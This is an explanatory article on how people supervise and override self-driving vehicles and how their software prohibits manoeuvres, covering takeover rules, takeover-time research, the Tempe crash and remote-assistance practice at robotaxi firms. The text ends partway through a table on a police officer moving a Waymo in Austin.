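# Human override and prohibited manoeuvres in self-driving vehicles

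## What does it mean to supervise and override a self-driving vehicle?

A self-driving vehicle is a car, taxi, bus or truck whose software can steer, brake and accelerate through traffic by itself. In some private cars, the person in the driver's seat must stay ready to take over, while driverless taxis and trucks run with nobody at the wheel. In a trade-press round-up for December 2026 in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, Walford (2026) reports that a fully driverless service has newly opened on the Las Vegas Strip, that driverless taxi fleets are growing on three continents, and that Ford plans to offer a hands-free driver-assistance system on a $28,350 electric pickup.

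In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, applies to vehicles ranging from light four-wheelers and cars to buses and heavy trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules.

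Self-driving vehicles have two safeguards. People can override the software, which means changing or stopping what it is doing. The software's designers also prohibit certain manoeuvres, such as passing a school bus while children are boarding.

### From sensors to steering

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that do all the driving while switched on. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines many of the field's terms. Driving here covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination or when to set off.

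*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf et al., 2026) divides driving into three stages, sense, plan and act. When a vehicle approaches a cyclist from behind, a perception module works out the vehicle's position and detects the cyclist in data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A prediction module then estimates where the cyclist will be in the next few moments. One planning module selects an action, such as overtaking or waiting; another plots a collision-free path for that action; and a third sets the speed along the path. A control module then converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. This process repeats for as long as the vehicle drives.

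A person's input can enter at any of these stages. If a remote employee tells the vehicle that an object ahead is harmless, that information enters at the sensing or planning stage, and the ADS keeps driving. If the employee instead controls the steering and brakes directly, the employee is driving. Prohibitions mostly take effect at the planning stage, where the software can discard a path before the vehicle follows it.

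Every ADS on the road also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. The domain might be limited to motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, or to a single city centre. Eventually a vehicle will reach the edge of its domain or a part will fail, and a person or an automated system will have to respond.

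### Who watches the road, and who acts when something fails

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5, largely by how duties are divided between the human and the system. The levels relevant to override are 2, 3 and 4.

At level 2 the software steers and controls speed, but the person must watch the road the whole time and correct the software immediately when it gets something wrong. This applies even to hands-free systems. The person is still the driver, and the standard does not count a level 2 system as an ADS.

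At level 3, the ADS monitors the road and the person may look away. The person must respond when the vehicle issues a transition demand, its request that they take over (SAE calls this a "request to intervene"). The ADS should keep driving for at least several seconds after the demand. SAE compares the person's state of mind to that of someone who can notice a fire alarm without monitoring it. The person must also react to obvious trouble, such as a burst tyre, even if the vehicle issues no demand.

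At level 4, the ADS monitors the road and handles its own failures. Everyone aboard is a passenger, including anyone in the driver's seat. People may still intervene where the design allows it, but the vehicle must be able to reach safety without them.

The levels apply to individual features, not whole vehicles. One car can offer level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and nothing on the road home, so the person has to know which role they hold at any moment. The levels also describe intended roles. The manufacturer sets the level, and a driver at level 2 has the same duties whether or not they watch the road. "Level 4" indicates who is supposed to handle a failure, but does not measure how well the vehicle handles one.

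### In the loop, on the loop, on call

Engineers and policymakers often describe human oversight by the person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle of sensing and acting described above.

With a human in the loop, the vehicle does not act unless a person does something. In a parking feature that SAE describes, for example, the driver gets out and holds down a button on the key fob while the car moves itself into a space. If a dog runs behind the car, the driver lets go and the car stops.

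When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, the vehicle carries on. An example is a driver who watches the road while using a hands-free level 2 system on a motorway.

A person on call does not watch the vehicle until summoned. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident involving such a person in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty level 4 Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles,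 with human drivers, also passed the bus. The findings are preliminary and the board has not yet settled on a probable cause, but the incident challenges the idea of the human as a backstop, because the software had stopped the car correctly and the agent's answer set it moving again.

The vocabulary is not settled. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2019) was written for a working group of researchers, carmakers and officials from Europe, North America and Japan. It defines a driver as in the loop only when physically controlling the vehicle and monitoring the situation. By that definition, the person with the key fob is probably just on the loop, and someone who steers while daydreaming is out of it. Merat and colleagues treat these positions as points on a continuum. They also doubt that design intent settles the driver's position at level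 3. The design takes the driver out of the loop, but in practice drivers may need to keep watching to respond to a transition demand.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the metaphor does more harm than good. They write that "on the loop" usually means only that a person could intervene but does not have to. The phrase doesn't specify what the person can see, when they can act or whether acting has any effect. The paper is mainly about software that makes decisions in fields such as health care and finance, and it accepts that a robot's control system contains a real loop. A vehicle's control system contains one too, but the paper's questions are still the right ones to ask any company that advertises human oversight of its cars.

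### Who can override, and what they can change

Several people can influence a self-driving vehicle, and their powers differ a great deal.

| Person | What they can change |
|---|---|
| Driver (levels 2 and 3) | Steering, speed, path and route; can switch the automation off at once |
| On-board safety monitor, an employee who rides along during trials or early service | From the driver's seat, everything a driver can; from another seat, often little more than a stop |
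| Passenger (level 4) | The destination; can ask for a stop |
| Remote staff | Can order a stop, advise the ADS or give it a new path; in some services can steer directly |
| Police and firefighters | Can stop or redirect the vehicle by signals, voice or a roadblock, or through the operator |
| Fleet operator | Routes, service areas, whether vehicles run at all, and the software in every vehicle |

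The driver has the most complete power to override. Under the SAE standard, level 2 and 3 automation disengages immediately when the person asks. At level 4, the ADS may delay disengaging until it has stopped the vehicle or somebody is actually driving, and the standard allows designs that never let a person take over in an emergency. The standard's reason is that a passenger who grabs the wheel halfway through an evasive manoeuvre could increase the risk of a crash.

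A police officer has limited power over a self-driving vehicle. SAE gives the example of an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. Under the standard, the officer has changed the conditions around the vehicle but is not driving it, and whether the vehicle obeys depends on whether the ADS can detect and interpret the announcement. If it can't, the officer has to go through the fleet operator, which represents the vehicle to police and emergency services.

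The fleet operator can change how thousands of vehicles behave with one software update, which no driver or remote assistant can do, but it is not the quickest to intervene. On 10 December 2025, Waymo notified the US road-safety regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, after reports of its cars passing stopped school buses. The recall did not end the problem immediately. According to the NTSB, the Austin school district's reports include incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026.

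### The minimal risk condition

Many overrides end in a stop, as do most failures that a level 4 vehicle handles alone. The result is called the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip.

The term "minimal risk condition" suggests more safety than its definition requires. Under the SAE definition, a vehicle reaches this condition whether it pulls onto the shoulder or stops in its lane. UN guidance is similarly loose. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an amendment to it, the vehicle should be at a full stop with the parking brake on, and it may be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. ISO's (2024) standard for the manoeuvre used to reach this condition does distinguish a stop in the traffic lane from a stop on the shoulder.

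The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has proposed distinguishing between "attainable" and "expected" minimal risk conditions. The attainable condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given all its limitations, including those of its automated driving system (ADS). The expected condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring any weaknesses in the ADS. If a car stops in a live lane beside an empty shoulder because its software cannot plan a path onto the shoulder, it has reached the attainable condition but not the expected one. SAE's definition corresponds to the attainable version, so a company can truthfully report that its vehicle reached a minimal risk condition when most people would say it had blocked the road.

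### Three kinds of prohibition

Prohibitions differ in how much room they leave for exceptions.

Few manoeuvres can be prohibited absolutely, because it is usually possible to think of an exception. For example, cars are normally forbidden to drive against the traffic on a motorway, but after a serious crash police sometimes turn a whole queue round and send it back the way it came.

Other prohibitions depend on a condition. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. The software therefore needs a rule against passing a stopped school bus unless its signals are off. Even a well-written rule of this kind can fail, because it depends on correctly detecting whether the signals are on. In Austin, the car sent a remote agent a query about whether the signals were on, and the agent's wrong answer allowed the car to proceed.

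The remaining kind of prohibition should be broken when obeying it would cause something worse. A car should avoid crossing a solid centre line, but if a child runs out and the opposite lane is empty, it should cross. The software therefore has to compare outcomes, which engineers express as numerical penalties or as a ranking of rules. If it treats the solid line as an absolute prohibition instead, the car will be stuck behind a broken-down van until someone moves the van.

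### How the two safeguards depend on each other

People cannot replace prohibitions, mainly because a car moves too fast for them to intervene in time. At 35 mph, the limit on the Austin street, a car covers about 16 metres every second. A person on call has to notice the request, understand the scene and decide what to do, and by then the car may have travelled the length of a football pitch. Even a driver watching the road needs time to react. The software therefore has to rule out, without human help, anything that must not happen within the next second or two.

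Prohibitions fail in cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee. SAE describes a level 4 vehicle that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to go on. The prohibition on hitting large objects was sensible, but it had no exception for empty bags, so the vehicle would have stayed stopped without a person's help.

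Having a person supply the missing exception also weakens the rule's protection. Shi and colleagues point out that when a remote assistant marks an area as drivable, the ADS may ignore an object it had already detected there, so its collision avoidance can no longer be relied on. They conclude that the assistant must watch continuously while the vehicle is outside its operational design domain. On that stretch of road, preventing a collision depends on the remote assistant, who reacts more slowly than the software.

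## How quickly can a person in the vehicle take over?

A person in the driver's seat can act sooner than anyone outside the car, because the wheel and pedals are within reach and no data link adds a delay. Their response time depends a lot on what they were doing beforehand. In one experiment, the fastest driver took control in under two seconds and the slowest needed more than twenty-five.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for this handover. It covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 feature that steers and controls speed at up to 130 km/h. The feature may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways.

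### Taking the controls

Under the regulation, drivers can switch the system off with a dedicated button, by steering, or by using a pedal while holding the wheel. Each method has guards against switching the system off by accident. The button must require a deliberate action, such as a double press or a long press. The car must also ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when the system switches off, for example with a button on the steering wheel.

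For steering, the car measures how hard and for how long the driver turns the wheel, and lets the driver override its steering once the input passes a threshold. The regulation doesn't set a number for this threshold, so each manufacturer chooses its own and justifies it to the technical service, the body that tests the car for approval. The threshold must also vary with how attentive the driver seems, which the car judges from the direction of their eyes or head. This is presumably meant to let a driver who is looking at the road take over with a lighter touch than one who knocks the wheel while reaching for a bag.

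A driver can override the system's speed control by braking harder than the system does. The accelerator may override it too, but only within the regulation's other limits. Neither pedal switches the system off unless the driver is also holding the wheel. A driver who presses a pedal without holding the wheel gets a transition demand, and the system keeps steering in the meantime. Without that rule, a tap on the brake could leave a car at motorway speed with nobody steering.

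According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules contain exceptions. The car may weaken or ignore the driver's input if it is about to cause a collision, for example when a startled driver wrenches the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may also delay switching the system off until the danger has passed. After a severe failure, the manufacturer can use its own strategy, which the technical service must assess.

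The car must record every time it reduces or suppresses the driver's input. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a British proposal from May 2026 to replace "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction. That wouldn't remove the mismatch, because the car can also delay deactivation.

### A transition demand, step by step

The reason for a transition demand determines when the car must issue it. For an event known in advance, such as reaching its motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. For system failures and unexpected events such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects them.

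The United Nations regulation then sets this sequence:

| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, and shuts off any film or game on its built-in screens. It keeps driving and may slow down. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Steps up the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel. |
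| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, switches on the hazard lights and begins to stop. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². |
| Once stopped | Switches the system off. The driver cannot use it again until they have restarted the engine. |

The driver can end the sequence at any point by steering, or by taking hold of the wheel while looking at the road. After a severe failure, the car may skip the ten seconds and begin to stop at once.

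A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while it is stopping, which gives it a chance of reaching the hard shoulder. A car approved only for lower speeds may stop in its lane.

At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² adds another 163 metres, so it could travel more than half a kilometre between the first warning and a standstill. Yet the regulation requires the car's sensors to detect only what is within 150 metres ahead at that speed, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. A transition demand is therefore no use when a stationary lorry is first detected at the limit of that range. The regulation instead requires the system to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. The ten seconds are for situations that develop slowly, such as an approaching exit or worsening rain.

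These timings are still current. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list that starts with the proposal for this version of the rules, summarises four later supplements, and none changes the four-second or ten-second steps. Manufacturers may soon have another route to approval. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a further supplement, which went forward for a vote in June 2026, would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new UN regulation on automated driving. The secretary of the UN working party expects that regulation to enter into force in January 2027, CTV News reports. The new regulation relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's own safety case and on monitoring after sale, as a Japanese official explained in a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

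### How long drivers take in experiments

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers needed to take control when nothing urgent was happening. Its 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, drove a simulator at 70 mph with and without a distracting task. The engineering magazine Eureka reported that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. Drivers were generally slower with the distracting task, and their times varied more.

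The slowest time is more than double the ten seconds in the UN rules, so a car that followed those rules could already have been braking to a stop. Some of the slow drivers may not have hurried because the experiment gave them no reason to. But many real transition demands will be just as undramatic, and a car on a motorway keeps covering distance while an unhurried driver takes over. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers plan for the whole range of times as well as the average.

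Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 experiments in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. A sound or vibration worked better than a visual warning alone. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time.

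The finding on handheld devices reveals a gap in the UN rules. A transition demand shuts off the car's built-in screens but not a phone the driver is holding.

Zhang and colleagues also found that average takeover times and their spread rise together. Situations that slow the typical driver also tend to make some drivers very slow. Those drivers don't show up in the pooled figures because the analysis used each group's average. Martens and Zhang (2020) make this point about their own meta-analysis in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, and add that collisions come from the outliers.

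A small difference in time can decide whether a car stops. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and its driver needs 2.7 seconds to take over:

30 m/s × 2.7 s = 81 m

If the car holds its speed, it covers those 81 metres before the driver takes over. If a stationary vehicle is 150 metres ahead when the warning sounds, the driver then has 69 metres left. Firm braking, at 5 m/s², would take 90 metres to stop the car, so it would hit the vehicle at about 52 km/h. A driver who took over one second sooner would stop with nine metres to spare. At the same speed, the car would cover 771 metres during the slowest takeover that Eriksson and Stanton recorded, which took 25.7 seconds.

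### Holding the wheel and understanding the road

Takeover time usually means the time until the driver first does something to the controls. A driver can grab the wheel within a second and then swerve into the next lane without looking first. Martens and Zhang point out that the meta-analysis measured only the time, not how well people drove afterwards.

In newer experiments, researchers try to measure both the speed and the quality of a takeover. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers in a simulator took over in nine scenarios combining three levels of traffic with three distracting tasks. The researchers recorded reaction times, the drivers' own ratings of each takeover, and objective measures of how well they drove. They related these to each driver's situational awareness (their grasp of what was happening around the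 car) and spare capacity (the attention they had left over). Under this approach, a quick takeover doesn't count as good if the driver doesn't know what is in the next lane.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology that also measured whether drivers felt they had enough time. The simulated car drove at 100 km/h while the driver did an *n*-back task, a memory exercise in which people compare each item with one they saw a few steps earlier. Seven seconds (about 194 metres) before the car reached a crash scene, an alert told the driver to take over and steer round it. Afterwards, drivers rated how much time they would have liked, from ten seconds less to ten seconds more.

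Drivers probably take over more slowly on the road than in this kind of experiment. Each participant in Delft took over nine times, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. People in that position expect a request, and in the meta-analysis even one previous takeover was associated with faster responses. A commuter might go months without a transition demand and then get one in heavy rain.

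Cars can't yet directly detect whether a driver understands the situation. Under the UN rules, a driver counts as attentive if their eyes or head point mainly towards the road or their eyes are on the mirrors, and someone who looked up half a second ago can pass that test.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental ADS killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the seconds before the impact.

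The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It tracked her from then on but never identified her as a pedestrian, labelling her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash, each new label reset the tracking, so the software failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path.

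The system recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reported from the board's findings. Uber had programmed it to suppress emergency braking for one second, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. At 40 mph, the car travelled 18 metres in that second. With about 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator took hold of the wheel almost at the moment of impact.

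No one could have reacted to that alert in time. The fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed 1.9 seconds, nearly ten times as long as the operator had. Her chance to prevent the crash came earlier, while Herzberg was crossing a dry road under street lights. But according to the board's account of the interior video, reported by Bus & Motorcoach News, she was looking down towards her phone, near the bottom of the centre console. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video.

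Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the staff in each test car from two people to one, while its rival Cruise still used two, according to Fortune. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If so, better software could have prevented the death even with a distracted operator. The one-second delay made sense only if the operator was watching the road, and Uber had no reliable way to ensure that she was.

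### Keeping the driver watching

The operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg, according to the NTSB. Vigilance, the psychological term for the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, tends to fade with time on watch. Better software can make the problem worse, because almost every minute of watching will seem wasted if the car needs correcting once a year rather than every few minutes. The crash shows that an operator paid only to watch the road can stop watching, but one crash can't show how common such lapses are.

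The usual remedy is driver monitoring, in which the car uses sensors to monitor the driver and reacts if the driver seems absent or inattentive. The United Nations regulation requires it for automated lane keeping. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver unbuckles their seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't confirmed at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it must give a warning. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

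These limits are loose. If a driver falls asleep just after passing the checks, the rules allow 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the transition demand, and at least another ten before the car starts to stop. The total is 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h. A manufacturer can set its system to react sooner. A delay of this length may also be tolerable at level 3, where the software watches the road.

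The availability checks would not have helped in Tempe, where the software needed constant human supervision. The operator was awake, in her seat and moving her head, so she might well have passed them while looking at her phone. A car that depends on constant supervision has to check where the driver is looking and react within a second or two. Uber's car had a camera pointed at the operator, and investigators used the footage to work out where she had been looking. But the footage could have been used to warn her only if software or a person had been checking it during the drive.

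Even good gaze tracking can miss a driver who is looking ahead but thinking about something else. The UN rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that the car can detect an available driver, which is less demanding than showing that monitored drivers take over well.

### Safety monitors in robotaxis

Safety monitors in robotaxis have the same basic job as Uber's operator. When Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025 with about ten Model Y cars, a monitor sat in the front passenger seat of each, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*.

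From there, the monitor could do little except stop the car. In the first intervention that Teslarati saw on video, a robotaxi seemed confused by a delivery truck parking in front of it, and the monitor pressed "Stop in Lane" on the central touchscreen. To drive the car, the monitor had to get out and walk round to the driver's seat, sometimes with the car stopped in the middle of the road (Jalopnik, *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else*).

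Electrek (2025) called the seating arrangement "purely for optics" and argued that it made the service less safe. Tesla's motive is hard to establish from outside, but the safety argument doesn't depend on it. A monitor with a finger on a button may be able to stop the car quickly, since they don't have to find the wheel or work out where to steer. But they can't steer round a cyclist or accelerate out of the way of a car about to hit them from the side.

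Stopping is often good enough on a slow city street, but a car that stops in its lane on a highway becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it. Electrek reported that Tesla moved the monitors to the driver's seat when it extended the service to highways on 1 September 2025. There they had the full set of controls, but they were still limited by the same reaction times and lapses of attention as any other driver.

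Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, a guide for emergency services, nevertheless describes the robotaxi's software as level 4. Under that classification, the monitor is an extra precaution. But while Tesla kept monitors on board, the service's safety record reflected the work of both the software and the monitors.

Riders in Tesla's Cybercab have a Stop button between the ceiling lights. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, pressing it makes an immediate request to pull over, ends the ride and connects the rider to the company's support staff. The button works only as well as the software the rider is trying to overrule, because that software still has to find a place to stop and steer the car there.

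## What can people outside the vehicle make it do?

Most companies that run driverless taxis and trucks let their remote staff advise the software but not drive the vehicles. Tesla also lets its remote staff drive, slowly and as a last resort. Police, firefighters and ambulance crews can get a vehicle stopped or moved, though they usually need the remote staff's help.

Much of what the public knows about remote staff comes from seven companies' replies to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, who wrote to them in February 2026. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox also replied. The companies were describing their own operations and gave very little outside evidence.

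### A remote assistance session, step by step

Two documents describe a session in the most detail: Waymo's letter to Markey and Waymo's *Fleet response*, an explainer from 2024. Suppose a Waymo taxi comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and the ADS can't establish which lane they close. The session then runs like this:

1. The ADS sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. It stays in control of the car in the meantime. It may send a question even when it could carry on without an answer.
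2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent who has qualified for that type of request. The easiest requests are checks on whether the car is clean or occupied. Harder ones involve finding a way round an obstacle.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video to see how the scene developed.
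4. The agent answers. The answer may be a fact (the left lane is closed), a request to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, a path for the car to consider.
5. The ADS checks the answer against what its sensors detect at that moment. It then follows the suggestion, delays it or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car. If the first car still can't continue, it stays stopped, and Waymo may send a roadside crew to retrieve it.

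Most requests never get an answer, because the ADS usually resolves its own question first. The obstruction may simply have moved.

A Motional car typically stops before it requests help, then sends the agent its plan and a description of the situation. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. Zoox's agents can see the vehicle's next planned move.

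All seven companies rely on the vehicle's own check to catch a bad answer. In an example from Waymo, an agent suggested a route, but the car held back because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the proposed path. The check suits physical obstacles, which the sensors can detect whatever the agent believes. It is much weaker when the car needs help interpreting what it has detected. A car sends a question about cones, for example, because its own data haven't settled what they mean, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

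That may be why a Waymo car drove past the school bus in Austin after an agent mistakenly answered "No". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the incident as a reason to doubt that these vehicles ignore dangerous advice.

### On call, not on the loop

Waymo's agents answer requests and do not watch cars for signs of trouble. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison between these agents and aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight throughout. Tesla's staff likewise monitor a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it.

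It is less clear whether Zoox's remote staff are on the loop or on call. Zoox states in its letter that they monitor the fleet, but also that they are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. They are on the loop if they watch the vehicles' surroundings and can step in, but on call, like Waymo's staff, if they only watch battery levels and fault codes.

The law may not require anyone to watch the road either. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for commercial services, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require companies to continuously monitor each driverless vehicle's status and communication link. Software could do that by tracking faults and signal strength.

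People on call can help only if something alerts them. If a car's software confidently misclassifies a flooded street as a wet one, the car won't contact them. Tesla's riders can also request help themselves, and a Waymo car that detects a collision sends an alert for an operator to confirm. The Waymo car should pull over with or without the confirmation, but the alert comes too late for the operator to help prevent the collision.

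### What seven companies let their staff do

All seven companies describe their remote staff as assistants, but the replies to Markey give those assistants quite different powers.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | Cannot steer, brake or accelerate |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No access to the controls; the ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion |
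| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan, suggest another path, or direct it to move or stop | The ADS carries out a manoeuvre only if it is safe |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" in unusual situations | The ADS overrides input that could create a risk |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | The ADS has the final say over the path |
| Waymo | Answer questions and propose paths; a specialist team can prompt a short movement at 2 mph | The ADS can reject suggestions; the 2 mph tool is only for clearing a lane on a fast road |
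| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, and drive it directly | Direct driving starts at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph |

May Mobility's vehicles normally keep to behaviour that the company has approved in advance, but a human agent can allow an exception. The vehicle proposes an action, which the agent can approve or replace with another. Waymo has a similar arrangement for private driveways, which its cars normally avoid. In one example in Waymo's explainer, an agent helps a car make room for a truck on a narrow, blocked street, apparently by letting it use a driveway.

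Better software can reduce the need for some exceptions. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. It attributes the drop to improvements in how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. Motional does not give the total number of interactions, and all seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their staff intervene.

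Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. Members of its Event Response Team, its most experienced agents, can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph with its steering at fixed angles. The tool is meant to get a car out of the traffic lane when it has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote driver as someone at a distance who performs any part of the driving in real time. An agent who decides when the car moves and which way its wheels point is arguably doing that. Waymo maintains that it does not use remote driving, and says in its letter that nobody had used the tool outside training as of 17 February 2026.

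Companies have two main reasons for letting remote staff advise a vehicle but not drive it. One is delay, which matters much more when a person is steering than when they are answering a question. The other is security. Aurora argues that because its trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, an outsider cannot take control of one on the road. An intruder who sent false advice might still strand a truck, but its own collision avoidance would keep working.

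When remote advice fails, somebody may have to travel to the vehicle. A Motional car that remote staff can't help stays where it stopped until field staff arrive, even if it is blocking a traffic lane.

In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, including whether the agents' work counted as assistance rather than driving. Waymo believes this was the first audit of its kind. It says the auditors examined training and working practices, which would not show how reliably the cars reject bad advice.

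### Remote driving at Tesla

In its letter, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort. Staff can first change the car's route, nudge it a short distance or reboot its systems. If none of that works, the ADS can grant a remote operator direct control for a limited time. Tesla says this is meant to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it.

The letter is inconsistent about when a remote operator can take over. One answer allows it at up to 2 mph, while another requires the car to be stationary. Either way, the operator can't take control of a robotaxi at normal speed to prevent a crash, so the power is useful only for recovering a car that has stopped or nearly stopped.

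Remote operators have hit things even at these speeds. In July 2026 Walford reported that Tesla had filed four more crash reports with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and had formally classified one of the crashes as a remote operator collision. The fullest description of that collision comes from 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Chinese financial news site, so its details are less certain than the classification.

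According to that summary, a Model Y stopped in a residential cul-de-sac in Houston in May 2026 and needed help to leave. After remote assistance began, the car went onto a grassy slope. It hit a tree stump at 2 mph while the remote operator was trying to get it out. Nobody was hurt, and the car did not need a tow.

*Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026), a German news report, describes the Houston report as the first in which Tesla told the regulator that a remote operator had caused a crash. It was probably not the first such crash, since 金融界 reports that two similar ones appear in 17 older reports that Tesla disclosed in full in May. The Houston report was the first of Tesla's 22 to list the operator type as "remote".

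The operator hit a fixed object at 2 mph, which is slower than walking pace, so the damage was small. Tesla lists limits on speed and acceleration, and checks on the connection and the car's condition, but does not state whether the car will brake for an obstacle while a remote operator is driving. Automatic braking would matter more at the 10 mph maximum, where the car has 25 times the kinetic energy it has at 2 mph.

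*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, reports that the number of remote operator interventions in federal crash data had risen to five by November. The blog argues that these interventions cast doubt on Tesla's claim of level 4 automation.

The argument is only partly right, because a level 4 vehicle can still need a person to drive it away once it has stopped safely. But a robotaxi that needs a human driver to leave a cul-de-sac is less capable than a passenger might expect from the level 4 label. Five interventions also don't give a crash rate, because Tesla has not published how often its staff drive remotely.

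### How an officer moved a Waymo in Austin

A police officer or firefighter who finds a driverless vehicle in the way can contact the company by telephone or through a voice link in the vehicle. Depending on the design, remote staff may be able to immobilise the vehicle, send it somewhere else or let the officer in. If the vehicle has a steering wheel and pedals, the officer can switch off the ADS and drive it; otherwise, it may need a tow.

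Police in Austin, Texas, used this procedure after a mass shooting early one Sunday in March 2026. A Waymo car picking up a passenger near the scene tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video of what followed. The times are approximate.

| Time in the video | What happened |
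|---|---|
| Start | The car is blocking the ambulance. A bystander pleads with it to move. |
| 30 seconds | An officer arrives and scans a QR code on the side of the car to contact Waymo's staff. |
| 1 minute | The officer gets into the front seat. |
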